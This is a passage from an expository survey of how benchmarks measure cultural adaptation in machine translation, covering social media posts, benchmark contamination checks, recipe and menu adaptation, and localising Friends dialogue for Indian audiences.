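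Asking for semantic translation made the output less natural in 11 set-ups but raised fidelity in only five. One likely reason is that the models were already translating that way. Without either instruction, most produced text that resembled their semantic translations more than their communicative ones. A model's default score therefore partly reflects a cautious translation style that a one-sentence instruction can change.

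Both strategy prompts described the model as an award-winning literary translator, whereas the default prompt described it as a professional translation expert. Differences between either strategy and the default may therefore partly reflect the assigned role. Comparing the two strategies with each other avoids this problem.

The communicative prompt told models to adapt culture-specific items, but no set-up's adaptation score changed by more than about 0.1. The scoring rules may explain this. They allow full marks for any widely accepted translation of an item, so a model that already uses one can't raise its score by adapting the item further.

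### Cultural effectiveness

People write social media posts to get a reaction, so a translation should also get one. *Beyond Literal Translation* (May 2026) introduces a test of 1,002 Chinese posts about subjects such as pets, food, games and fitness, to be translated into English. The test scores the translations for cultural effectiveness, meaning that readers abroad understand what the writer intended and respond much as the original readers did.

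One post contains a remark that literally says the matter will stop being interesting if people talk about it openly. An English reader might take this as a comment about suspense, but the Chinese speaker means that everyone already understands and that going on would be tactless. The preferred translation in the paper begins "It's one of those things better left unsaid". No single word in the original is culture-specific, so there would be nothing to label in a test like CAMT.

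The scoring guide has two parts. Expressive accuracy covers meaning, tone, names and units of measurement. If a writer gives a man's weight as 180 *jin*, the translation must make clear that this is about 90 kilograms. Cultural adaptability covers slang, forms of address and whether the translation reads like a post originally written in English. A phrase that literally means the atmosphere is "pulled full" should become something like "the vibes are immaculate", and "Sisters, look here!" should become "Hey guys, check this out!" Venuti objected to the kind of domestication in the second example.

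Each translation gets a score from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 counts as effective. The scores below come from a model the researchers trained as a judge. The last two columns give COMET scores, which measure general translation quality, for these posts and for FLORES, a standard test of English sentences that translators put into many other languages.

| Model | Effective | Top mark | COMET, posts | COMET, FLORES |
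|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 90.8% | 38.3% | 85.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.4% | 25.4% | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.3% | 9.9% | 81.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 4.1% | 80.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.5% | 0.5% | 77.1 | 86.0 |

GPT-5 was almost level with Gemini 3, at 90.6 percent effective. Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

On FLORES, Gemini 3 scores less than two COMET points above a model small enough to run on a phone, which makes the small model look nearly as good. On the posts, the gap on the same measure is eight points, so the kind of text matters. The new scoring shows a much larger gap still.

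To assess cultural effectiveness, translation experts judged how readers ought to react, and the model judge learned from them. Nobody showed the translations to English-speaking social media users and recorded whether they laughed, replied or scrolled past. The email test comes closer to the real audience, because its raters belonged to the public that the translation was for.

The social media posts are also imitations, which annotators wrote in the style of a Chinese platform. Gemini 3 then removed posts that needed a picture or seemed of no interest to foreigners. It added slang, idioms or more expressive phrasing to most of the rest, which it rated too plain, and human reviewers checked the results. Because the test is dense with such language, a model may do better or worse on what people actually post.

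A training experiment shows how specific such skills can be, since some of what the models learned was evidently the style of one set of posts. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 artificial posts with translations that Gemini 3 had written and revised until the judge accepted them. Qwen3-8B's share of effective translations on the new test rose from 50.4 to 85.5 percent. On RedTrans, another social media test, its share of ineffective translations fell from 39.6 to 21.6 percent. On the Seed-X-Challenge, a third collection of colloquial text, that share barely fell, from 26.4 to 24.9 percent. The same training made the larger Qwen3-32B worse on the Seed-X-Challenge, raising its ineffective share from 15.2 to 25.4 percent.

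### Moving old sentences to new places

A model may also score well on FLORES because its training data included the test sentences, which have been public for years. In *CULTIVAR* (August 2026), Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues looked for signs of this by changing what the sentences are about while keeping their structure. They chose 200 FLORES sentences with at least two names each and had GPT-5.5 rewrite each one for a particular place. A sentence about an American governor and a city in Texas could become one about a German state premier and a city in Bavaria. A person who knew the place and both languages then accepted, edited or rejected each version.

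The result, Cultivar, covers 27 combinations of language and place. Its builders used substitution to make the test, but the models taking it only have to translate from each language into English. On average, annotators accepted 70 percent of GPT-5.5's versions unchanged, though the rate varied widely between them. The annotator for the Philippines changed seven of the 200, while the annotator who checked Hindi sentences set in Germany left only one unedited.

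If a model has learned to translate in general, its score should change little when the names change. Most of the 32 open models stayed within two BLEU points of their original score, and the average change was a loss of 0.49 points. The largest losses were 9.68 points for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a translation model from ByteDance, and 8.87 for Aya Expanse 8B.

Every model translated the same rewritten sentences, so harder sentences alone cannot explain why two models dropped so much. Chen and colleagues suspect that these two were too closely fitted to FLORES. They also checked whether models produced words from the original English sentences that no longer belonged in the new ones, which would suggest recall of the exact text. Seed-X did this slightly more than any other model, at 1.2 percent against an average of 0.9, but the difference is too small to count as direct evidence of memorisation.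 Seed-X may have learned the style of FLORES rather than its sentences. Both models were still among the best on Cultivar, so they do translate well, though the original test overstated their skill.

CanMT may be more exposed to this problem than FLORES. *The Great Gatsby* and *Don Quixote* have many published translations, and a model's training data may include many copies of some of them. Changing the names in a passage would be a useful check, but it would be much harder to do in a novel than in a news item.

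Cultivar also gives some evidence about local knowledge. Chinese sentences set in the United States scored 0.92 BLEU points above the FLORES originals, while those set in Britain scored 1.03 points below, China 1.51 below and Singapore 4.29 below. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' training data favours American content.

Their hand count of errors suggests a more mixed explanation. A Chinese speaker checked the output of ten models and found 277 errors in the sentences set in China, 279 in those set in Britain and 199 in those set in the United States. Most of the gap between China and the United States comes from 54 mistakes in spelling Chinese names in Latin letters, a task that doesn't arise with American names. Comparing Britain with the United States is more informative, because British and American names both start out in English and go through Chinese characters in the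 same way. Models made 171 errors with names in the British sentences and 131 in the American ones, and 22 errors with numbers and units compared with 5. A lack of local knowledge is the likelier cause of these differences, although one person adapted each set of sentences and may have chosen more obscure names for Britain.

Like CSI-Match, Cultivar mainly tests whether a model uses the right names for things. Its sentences are still informational prose, and idioms and customs caused very few of the errors counted by hand.

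### What richer texts leave unchanged

Novels, advertisements and social media posts answer much of the complaint that translation tests are shallow. They include tone, jokes and implied meaning, and they reveal differences between models that don't show up on FLORES. CanMT loses part of this advantage because it presents sentences one at a time. The model never sees a novel's preceding chapters, which contain much of what the novelist relies on.

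Most of these tests also still favour one rendering. CanMT's judge is given the published translation, which can reverse its assessment. In one case, a model had kept the Chinese unit *jin*. Without the published translation, the judge gave this 2 out of 7 for contextual accuracy and recommended kilograms. With the published translation, which also kept *jin*, it raised the score to 6. If the translator had converted the weight, the score would probably have stayed low. The email raters had no reference translation, so a model could in principle have earned full marks with a new pun unrelated to brie.

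A larger limit is that a translation has to keep the subject of its source text. One of the five emails advertises swimwear for the last days of summer, telling readers that Labor Day is here and it is time to pack a beach bag. The models had to translate it into Afrikaans for South Africa, where spring begins in early September and the workers' holiday is on 1 May, in autumn. A local marketing team would write a different email or send this one in another month. The raters could mark the translation down for not suiting its audience, but the instructions gave the models no reason to question whether the email should be sent at all.

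## What does adapting a recipe measure?

Someone adapting a recipe can change far more than someone translating a marketing email. A cook in Ohio who wants to make a Chinese soup needs ingredients that a nearby shop sells, amounts in familiar units and steps that suit the kitchen. If the soup turns out well, it hardly matters how closely the English text follows the Chinese. Cao, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues proposed the task as a test for language models in *Cultural Adaptation of Recipes* (October 2023). They pointed out that the task has clear goals: the cook must be able to follow the recipe, and the dish should be good.

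The differences between two recipes are also easy to identify. In one example, a red bean soup, the Chinese recipe lists "a moderate amount" of some ingredients, whereas American recipes use cups and inches. English-speaking cooks know the beans as adzuki beans. American recipes usually state the size of the pot and use the oven more, while Chinese recipes often include blanching to remove unwanted flavours, which English recipes rarely do. Adapting a recipe therefore involves ingredients, units, tools and actions at once, and changing one often requires changing another.

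### Pairing recipes by title

To train a model on this task, researchers need recipes for the same dish from both cultures. Cao and colleagues took theirs from two existing collections: RecipeNLG, which has over two million English recipes, and a set of 1.5 million recipes from the Chinese website Xiachufang. The recipes in one collection weren't matched to those in the other, so the team assumed that recipes with the same title describe the same dish.

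A program translated every Chinese title into English. A second program turned each title into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let the team measure how similar two titles were. For each recipe, they kept up to ten recipes from the other collection whose titles had a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. "Cabbage tomato beef soup" could pair with "Cabbage beef soup". The team chose the threshold after looking through the matches. The resulting dataset, CulturalRecipes, has about 44,000 source recipes in each direction, with roughly three matches each.

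This method will tend to miss dishes whose names need adapting. The name of one Sichuan dish literally means "husband and wife lung slices", but an English menu might call it "Sliced Beef in Chili Sauce". A literal translation of the Chinese name won't match the English one. The team avoided this problem in their test data by collecting titles from websites that list a dish's original name next to its adapted one.

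Even with well-translated titles, the assumption holds only loosely, because recipes with the same name can evidently be for rather different food. People later rated from 1 to 7 how well different versions preserved the source dish. English recipes matched by title to Chinese ones scored 4.3, and Chinese recipes matched to English ones scored 3.3.

The team therefore also built a test set of adaptations written for the purpose. Six volunteers adapted 25 Chinese recipes for English-speaking cooks and 41 English recipes for Chinese cooks, spending about six minutes on each. All were native Chinese speakers who knew English well and had cooked both kinds of food. Three of the researchers then corrected the adaptations. Volunteers could skip any recipe they didn't feel confident about, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

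### Tofu and ham

Cao and colleagues also looked for cultural counterparts by comparing how words are used in Chinese and English recipes. A program mapped the words from each language's recipes into a separate abstract space, placing words close together if they appear near similar words in the text. The team then aligned the two spaces using 15 pairs of words they considered culturally neutral, such as the words for salt, egg and bowl.

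Next they took the 100 most common Chinese words outside that list and looked at the five nearest English words to each. For 68 of the Chinese words, the five included a literal translation. The researchers judged that another 26 were close to a cultural equivalent and that the remaining six were errors. "Tofu" was close to "ham", "sausage" and "bacon", "chopsticks" to "fork" and "spatula", and "steam" to "bake".

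This is good evidence that Chinese and English recipes differ in more than language. It doesn't provide a list of safe substitutions, because the method finds words that play similar roles in recipes, regardless of how the ingredients taste. Replacing tofu with ham, for example, would make a vegetarian stir-fry unsuitable for vegetarians. The figure of 26 also depends partly on the researchers' judgment about which mismatches were cultural and which were accidental.

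### Rating one recipe at a time

The models tested included GPT-4 (the March 2023 version), the small Chinese model ChatGLM2, and an ordinary translation program that the team had trained further on the matched recipes. The team gave GPT-4 and ChatGLM2 a short instruction to convert the recipe to fit Western or Chinese cooking culture, knowledge and style.

Native speakers of the target language, recruited online, rated the results from 1 to 7 on grammar, consistency (whether someone could cook from the recipe as written), preservation of the source dish, and cultural appropriateness. The table gives the average scores for the last two.

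| Version | Preservation, into English | Appropriateness, into English | Preservation, into Chinese | Appropriateness, into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| ChatGLM2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Human writers | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Existing recipes found by title | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Translation program, trained on matched recipes | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

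For most of these averages, scores for individual recipes had a standard deviation of about 2 points. With only 41 recipes, each average is uncertain by about 0.3, so GPT-4's lead of 0.1 over the human writers in Chinese could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 1.4 in English is about three times the uncertainty in the difference and is unlikely to be luck. Only one person rated each version of a recipe, and each rater judged only three recipes after two practice ones, so it is impossible to tell how much of the spread comes from the recipes and how much from strict or lenient raters.

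Cao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 still falls short of human expertise when adapting English recipes for Chinese cooks. The human writers scored higher for grammar (5.8 against 5.3) and for preserving the original recipe, but both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The comparison in English is weaker evidence of GPT-4's skill than it looks, because the volunteers were writing in a second language. They scored 4.2 for grammar in English, compared with 5.8 in Chinese. Awkward English may also have lowered their scores for cultural appropriateness, since that criterion included whether the text read like a recipe from the target culture. GPT-4's English recipes were also longer, averaging 217 words to the volunteers' 97. A fuller recipe is easier to follow and may look more professional. GPT-4 clearly did better than these volunteers, but the study didn't compare it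 with an American food writer who knows Chinese cooking.

The existing English recipes are a useful check on what the ratings mean. People had written them for English-speaking cooks, yet they scored only 3.8 for appropriateness to that culture. Some raters may have considered a Chinese soup to be Chinese food even when the recipe came from an American website. Others may have been judging how well the recipe was written.

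### Keeping the item and explaining it

Cao and colleagues checked whether the models replaced foreign ingredients and methods, which is how a model could be expected to do well on this test. They tracked five culture-bound concepts, including steaming, baking and cheese, in a larger set of recipes. For each concept, they divided the number of literal translations in the output by the number of times the concept occurred in the source. For baking, they counted "bake", "roast", "broil" and "oven" in the English recipes and the corresponding Chinese word in the output.

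GPT-4 translated all five concepts literally at a high rate, often close to 100 percent. The rates were much lower in existing recipes from the target culture and for the translation program trained on such recipes. The program translated none of the 12 mentions of steaming literally.

GPT-4 could still score well because it kept the foreign item and helped the reader with it. In the red bean soup recipe, it replaced "a moderate amount" with definite quantities and gave other names or substitutes for Chinese ingredients. The count does not capture this kind of help. "Rice wine (or dry sherry)" would count as literal, just as "rice wine" alone would, although it gives the cook a choice.

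The trained translation program had the opposite problem. It turned the red bean soup into a quite different bean soup, with parsley in the steps and the beans listed twice. Its preservation scores suggest that its low rate of literal translation came partly from losing the original dish. The number of items a model replaces is therefore a poor measure of how well it adapts a recipe. Keeping an item and explaining it suits recipes particularly well, because cooks are used to notes and alternatives in ingredient lists.

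### Several right answers

The human-written test set contains one adaptation of each recipe, although another cook might have written an equally good one. Even the name of a dish can have more than one good translation. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) collected 4,275 dish names from the bilingual menus of Chinese restaurants in Britain for *Cultural Adaptation of Menus*. Translators sorted the names by how figurative they were.

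| Type of name | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No culture-specific item | 2,003 | – |
| Concrete | 1,658 | Sweet and sour pork |
| Creative | 494 | "Water-boiled fish", which comes in hot chilli oil |
| Abstract | 120 | "Ants climbing a tree", vermicelli with minced pork |

Zhang and colleagues accept both "Sichuan-style boiled fish" and "Poached fish fillet with chilli oil and herb" for the dish in the third row. The first gives the dish's origin and the second describes the food. Similarly, an English menu can use the name "Buddha Jumps Over the Wall" or the description "Steamed Abalone with Fish Maw in Chicken Broth". A diner who has heard of the dish will look for the name, while one with a shellfish allergy needs the description. A test with a single reference will usually give one of these versions a lower score.

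The team tried several instructions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. One had the model write three kinds of equivalent and choose the best. Another had it describe the ingredients and cooking method in neutral wording. The team tested both with and without a recipe for the dish or a similar one. When the models had a recipe, choosing among equivalents scored higher on the automatic measure COMET, but human raters preferred neutral wording. With GPT-4o, neutral wording and a recipe together raised the human ratings by 1.3 points out of 10 for concrete names, 2.8 for creative ones and 3.2 for abstract ones. Choosing among equivalents with a recipe raised them by 0.7, 1.0 and 2.4.

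Those ratings covered only 45 names and came from native Chinese speakers. The raters were well placed to judge a translation's accuracy, but less so to judge whether it would help a British diner who had never seen the dish.

Supplying a recipe helped most with figurative names. A model given the ingredients of "ants climbing a tree" is unlikely to translate it as a dish of insects. For concrete names, the recipe sometimes made the translation worse. The Chinese term for "sweet and sour" is used with pork, chicken or fish, so the closest recipe the system could find might be for the wrong dish.

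A whole recipe allows many more choices than a name. Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues (2025), in *Culinary Crossroads*, give the example of a Mexican recipe with nopal, an edible cactus. A cook in Spain would probably want a substitute, and several ingredients would work. The team had models adapt 500 recipes from seven Latin American countries for Spain. All the recipes were in Spanish, so the models were adapting within one language.

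Each system produced five versions of every recipe. Ingredient variety is the number of different ingredients across the five versions divided by the total number listed, so five versions with identical ingredients would score 0.2. Closeness to the source is an automatic measure of how similar the versions are in meaning to the source recipe. For cultural fit, the team trained a program to predict a recipe's country from its title and ingredients. The CultureScore is the average probability the program gave to Spain, and this score agreed moderately well with two human raters.

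| Source of the five versions | Ingredient variety | CultureScore | Closeness to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 with Spanish recipes as examples | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| CARRIAGE with Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CARRIAGE with Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Existing Spanish recipes, unchanged | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In the second row, a search program found similar Spanish recipes and gave them to the model as examples. Surprisingly, with these examples the model's versions stayed closer to the Latin American source and looked less Spanish. They used a wider range of ingredients but were more alike in overall meaning. In about three-quarters of cases, the model relied mainly on one or two of the five examples across all five attempts. CARRIAGE, the team's own system, gives the model a different example each time and tells it to avoid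 its earlier versions.

Across the systems, adapted recipes that stayed closer to the source tended to score lower for cultural fit. A model is unlikely to get top scores for both, so its result depends on how a test weighs them. A cook who misses a dish from home would weigh them differently from one who wants a quick dinner.

The last row shows a weakness of the CultureScore. Recipes that were already Spanish scored 0.50, lower than the 0.59 for CARRIAGE with Qwen2.5. The search had picked them because they resembled Latin American dishes, which makes them harder for the program to identify as Spanish. But the score must also reward typical ingredients, so a model could raise it by writing recipes that are more stereotypically Spanish than what people in Spain cook.

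Hu and colleagues found that models fall back on common ingredients. Across all 500 recipes, every method reduced the variety of ingredients compared with the originals, and models reduced it most. A rater who sees one recipe at a time can't notice this, because a common ingredient looks reasonable in any single recipe.

### Measuring change across thousands of recipes

Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2025), in *Crossing Boundaries*, compared large numbers of recipes to test whether recipes change more when they travel between more distant cultures. They searched RecipeNLG for titles that mention a country or nationality and built GlobalFusion, a dataset covering 500 dishes, each tied to a country of origin. On average, a dish has 61 reference recipes from that country and 209 variations, most of them from elsewhere. Moroccan couscous has 167 reference recipes and 426 variations from 35 countries,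 including a Jamaican one with jerk seasoning and pineapple.

Their measures rest on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If P stands for the word frequencies in the reference recipes and Q for those in the new recipe, then

D(P, Q) = a × KL(P‖M) + b × KL(Q‖M), where M = aP + bQ.

M is a mixture of the two texts, with weights a and b that add up to 1 and reflect how much text each side contains. KL(P‖M) is the average of log₂(frequency in P / frequency in M) over the words in P. Suppose the weights are equal and one text is half "lamb" and half "couscous", while the other is half "chicken" and half "couscous". "Couscous" adds nothing because it is equally frequent in both. "Lamb" and "chicken" add 0.25 each, so the divergence is 0.5. Identical texts score 0, and texts with no words in common score 1 when the weights are equal.

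Carichon and colleagues derive five measures from this idea:

- Newness: the share of words that have become markedly more or less frequent, with more weight on words that appear than on words that disappear.
- Uniqueness: the divergence between the new recipe and all the reference recipes taken together.
- Difference: the share of reference recipes that are further from the new recipe than they typically are from one another.
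- New surprise: how often the new recipe puts words close together that never occur together in the reference recipes, as "jerk" and "couscous" might.
- Divergent surprise: how much the usual neighbours of the shared words have changed.

The study compared the results with four kinds of distance between countries. Distance in values is based on the World Values Survey, a survey of people's beliefs in many countries. The table shows the correlations for recipes written by people. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

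| Measure | Values | Geography | Language | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Uniqueness | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Difference | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| New surprise | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Divergent surprise | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Four of the five measures rise with every kind of distance, but only slightly. Even the strongest correlation, 0.27, accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation in new surprise. With about 100,000 recipes, such small effects are statistically clear, but they are far too small to predict how much any particular recipe will change.

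### Can language models cook Jamaican couscous?

A follow-up study, *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026), tested whether models show the same pattern. It used the same 500 dishes, with variations from 130 countries, and eight open models, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The prompts named a dish and asked for a version from a particular country, such as Jamaica. Some also included a word such as "traditional" or "creative". The models produced about 1.3 million usable recipes.

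The models' recipes did not follow the human pattern. New surprise, which had the strongest link with cultural distance in human recipes, fell as distance grew in all eight models. Difference also fell, except in the two Gemma models, where it barely changed. Uniqueness still rose with distance, though much less than in human recipes. The models matched people best on newness, the only measure almost unrelated to distance. Larger, newer and more multilingual models came no closer to the human pattern.

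Most models diverged more than people did on every measure, even when writing a recipe for the dish's own country. Whether the prompt asked for something traditional or something new also made little difference. Carichon and colleagues suggest that the models produce novelty by adding unusual words, while losing what makes a recipe culturally specific.

That may be right, but scores near the maximum would also hide a cultural pattern. With prompts for creative recipes, Qwen3's difference score averaged more than 0.99. Almost every reference recipe was beyond the threshold, so the score could hardly rise for a more distant country. Gemma 2 averaged between 0.66 and 0.82, which left more room to rise, and it was one of the two models whose difference score didn't fall with distance.

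A penalty on repeating words may have raised the scores. The team used it to avoid repetitive text, but a recipe has to repeat words because its steps mention the ingredients again. The penalty may have led the models to choose unusual words instead, and may also help to explain why they often failed to use the ingredients they had listed. Running the models again without the penalty would be a simple way to check.

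The team also converted the models' intermediate calculations into words at several stages of processing. When a model processed human recipes, the differences between a dish's home version and its foreign variations were faint in the early and middle stages and clearer towards the end. For the model's own recipes, the differences stayed smaller even at the end. The researchers take this to mean that the models lose cultural information during processing, but one would also expect smaller differences if the models' recipes contained less of that information in the first place.

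### Wrong countries and common ingredients

Some findings are easier to interpret. When the prompt named a country, the recipe's title mentioned a different one in 15 to 40 percent of cases, which is a plain failure to follow the request. Models often replaced Taiwan and Japan with China, and Tunisia with Morocco.

When the prompt gave no country, the recipe's title named a country other than the dish's recorded origin in 25 to 50 percent of cases. This counts less against the models, because GlobalFusion lists Italian and Mexican lasagne as separate dishes, and a prompt that asks only for lasagne doesn't specify which one.

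Human variations kept nearly all the core ingredients of the original dish, while most models dropped a noticeable share of them. Onion, garlic, salt and oil were among the models' most frequent ingredients, largely regardless of the country, which fits the reliance on common ingredients that Hu and colleagues found. In Carichon and colleagues' example of a Jamaican couscous, the human versions mix Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while the model's version is mostly Jamaican.

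Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. The raters in CulturalRecipes might have given the mostly Jamaican dish a high score for cultural appropriateness and a low one for preservation. The models also had a harder task than GPT-4 did with the red bean soup, because they received only the name of a dish, without a recipe whose ingredients they could keep.

The human recipes are a doubtful standard as well. They all come from English-language websites, and each is assigned to the country named in its title, so a recipe for "Jamaican" couscous may have been written by someone in Ohio. Carichon and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, noting that "Indian curry" is a British dish, and they corrected the cases they found. If many such recipes remain, the human pattern partly reflects how English-speaking cooks imagine distant cuisines, and a model could fail to match it without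 knowing any less about what people cook in Jamaica.

### What a rating misses, and what a correlation misses

A model can easily score well on ratings but poorly on correlation, or the reverse. Suppose it turned every dish into a sensible, tasty recipe with onion, garlic and one local spice. Each recipe might earn a good rating, but the recipes would change about as much for a neighbouring country as for a distant one, so the correlation would be close to zero. A program that added more random words for more distant countries would produce the right correlation, but its recipes would be unusable.

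Ratings are therefore better for deciding whether someone can use a particular recipe, while comparing many recipes is better for finding patterns that a single recipe can't show. Cao and colleagues had too few human-written adaptations to look for such patterns, and Carichon and colleagues didn't have anyone judge or cook the models' recipes.

The models are also dated. The GPT-4 ratings are for a model from March 2023, and none of the later recipe studies repeated them with a newer model. Hu and colleagues used small open models from 2024, and the couscous study included no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

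Newer models recognise most dishes. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and ten other models on questions that match dishes with pictures, ingredients and cooking steps. The leading models chose the right answer from four options 94 to 97 percent of the time. When they had to choose which of four Chinese regional cuisines a dish belonged to, none was right more than 56 percent of the time. The models averaged 78 percent on dishes from Sichuan and 19 percent on dishes from Anhui, a province in eastern China.

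Models were 7 to 18 points more accurate when they had only the dish's name, so the pictures caused part of the difficulty. Recognising a dish is also a different skill from adapting one. Still, regional differences matter to cooks. Cao and colleagues note that the staple is rice in southern China and wheat in the north, but their test treats Chinese cooking as a single culture for simplicity. A model could therefore do well on it without knowing how to adapt a recipe for a cook in Anhui instead of one in Sichuan.

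## What does replacing cultural references in dialogue measure?

Singh and colleagues used dialogue adaptation to test how well models connect the things of one culture with those of another. A recipe writer can put "or dry sherry" in brackets after an unfamiliar ingredient, but a sitcom character would sound unnatural telling a friend that they ate at "Wendy's, an American fast food chain". Adapting dialogue therefore pushes a model towards replacing the reference, and the substitute has to fit what the other characters say next.

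### Marking what is foreign in *Friends*

The team took 1,110 short conversations (11,812 turns) from the American sitcom *Friends* and chose India as the target culture. Three Indian annotators marked 3,192 occurrences of items that might need adapting, discussing disagreements until they reached a consensus. They used Newmark's five categories and four more: slang and figures of speech, offensive content, taboo subjects, and humour. An automatic method like the one behind CAMT found only a fraction of these items.

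The annotators also graded how foreign each item is to India:

- Level 1: foreign in origin but now common, such as chocolate, coffee and cricket.
- Level 2: recognisable but less familiar, such as sushi, beer and Christmas.
- Level 3: largely unknown, such as rodeos, graham crackers and Thanksgiving.

The team left level 1 out of the analysis. Some of the grades are debatable because the annotators had to imagine a typical viewer for the whole country. Christmas, for example, is a public holiday in India, and millions of Indian Christians celebrate it.

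Three open models from Meta then wrote Indian versions of the conversations in English: Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B (the last figure is billions of parameters). They had instructions to replace references foreign to India and soften offensive or taboo content, while keeping the intent and the humour. They also had to keep the characters' names and write exactly one line for each original line.

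Staying within English avoids the difficulty of translation and makes scoring easier, since a program can search the new version for the old word. Singh and colleagues suggest that between-language adaptation is within-language adaptation plus machine translation. That may be too simple, because many Indians switch between English and another language within a conversation, and the instructions ruled this out.

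The instructions also included two worked examples. In one, a Beatles concert becomes a concert by the Indian singer Shreya Ghoshal, the White House becomes the Red Fort in Delhi, and a couple who kissed now shake hands. Nearly every line changes. This probably influenced how much the models altered the dialogues, so examples with fewer changes might have led them to alter less.

### Counting what changed

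The simplest score is the percentage of items edited. A program looks for each marked item in the adapted dialogue, allowing for small differences in spelling, and the score is

100 − the percentage of marked items it still finds.

Llama-2 70B edited 45 percent of the items, Llama-3 8B 82.8 percent and Llama-3 70B 79.7 percent. The models changed level 3 items more often than level 2 items, which suggests that their edits depended on how foreign an item was and were not random.

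The score doesn't measure whether a change was good, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model edits the line "Mom makes a turkey every Thanksgiving" by replacing "turkey" with "rickshaw" and "Thanksgiving" with "traffic jam." It scores 100 percent because it changed both items. If it had kept Thanksgiving and replaced only the turkey, it would have written a far better line but scored 50 percent. Deleting an item also counts as editing it.

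A perfect score isn't necessarily the goal either. Singh and colleagues point out that many uses of adaptation don't require changing every item, and that keeping some can preserve a text's cultural character. Their annotations record how foreign each item is, but not whether the line would be better without it.

The team also used a model, Mixtral, as a judge to list every significant edit, including edits to words the annotators had not marked. It found 3,256 edits by Llama-2 70B, 5,747 by Llama-3 70B and 12,177 by Llama-3 8B. If each edited item took one edit, marked items account for about 44 percent of the changes by the two larger models but only 22 percent of those by Llama-3 8B. Llama-3 8B evidently rewrote much that needed no adapting. In one conversation it renamed Monica "Nalini" and her friend Franny "Riya", despite the instruction to leave names alone.

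### More local, less natural

Mixtral also rated each whole dialogue from 1 to 5 on qualities including localisation, meaning how thoroughly the version fits an Indian audience, and stereotyping, where 1 is the best score. On a sample, its ratings broadly followed those of human raters.

| | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked items edited | 45% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Localisation | 3.53 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
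| Naturalness | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| Content preserved | 4.56 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| Stereotyping | 1.18 | 1.62 | 1.37 |

Llama-2 70B localised least but did best on the other three ratings. The test's design partly explains this, because a model that returned the original dialogue unchanged would presumably score well on naturalness and content, and could hardly stereotype Indians. Those three ratings are therefore informative only alongside the localisation rating.

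Still, the harm from localising more varies between models. Llama-3 70B did better than Llama-3 8B on all four ratings while making less than half as many edits. Llama-2 70B's more localised dialogues tended to be less natural and more stereotyped, but localisation and naturalness were unrelated in Llama-3 70B's dialogues. The harm seems to depend on how well a model chooses its substitutes and how many needless changes it makes.

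Stereotyping probably rises because the quickest way to make a line sound Indian is to use something everyone associates with India. One conversation mentions Monica's new boyfriend, "Paul the Wine Guy", whom all three models renamed Rohan. Llama-2 70B made him a yoga guy with no spark in his chakra, Llama-3 8B an IT guy, and Llama-3 70B a café owner. Even so, the average stereotyping scores that Mixtral gave are close to the bottom of the scale.

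The same conversation shows how softening taboo content can change the plot. Franny guesses that Monica has had sex. Llama-2 70B kept this, while Llama-3 70B changed it to a romantic getaway. Llama-3 8B had Franny guess that Monica had got married and ask who the lucky man was. This makes the line more suitable for a family audience, but it implies that Monica has a husband, whereas in the series Paul, the man in question, is gone after one episode.

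### When one reference depends on another

Replacing Wendy's with Haldiram's, an Indian chain of snack shops and restaurants, works well if a line only needs a familiar place to eat. Substitution is harder when a joke depends on a particular property of the item being replaced.

In one scene, Chandler says he would rather be Mr. Peanut than Mr. Salty, the peanut and pretzel mascots of two American snack brands. Joey disagrees because Mr. Salty is a sailor and so must be "the toughest snack there is". Llama-3 70B replaced the mascots with Haldiram's and Bikano, two Indian snack companies, and had Joey argue that Bikano is a strong brand. The substitution keeps the snack theme and makes the references Indian, but it loses the joke, which needs two characters who could get into a fight.

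Another of Joey's speeches compares women to flavours of ice cream, which come "with Jimmies, or nuts, or whipped cream". One model changed Jimmies, which are sugar sprinkles, to tamarind chutney, a sauce that Indians eat with savoury snacks. It would be an odd topping for ice cream, so the edit makes sense only if the ice cream also becomes something savoury. The flavours would then have to change, and Joey's closing advice to grab a spoon would have to suit the new food.

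Singh and colleagues list the tamarind chutney as an example of transformation, which replaces an item with something familiar that isn't a direct equivalent. Another example in the same list changes "Poulet" to "Dhoni", the name of a famous Indian cricketer. Readers can't judge this edit without the surrounding line. Dhoni could be a good choice if Poulet is a sportsman and the game has become cricket, but the new line is nonsense if the word has its ordinary French meaning, chicken.

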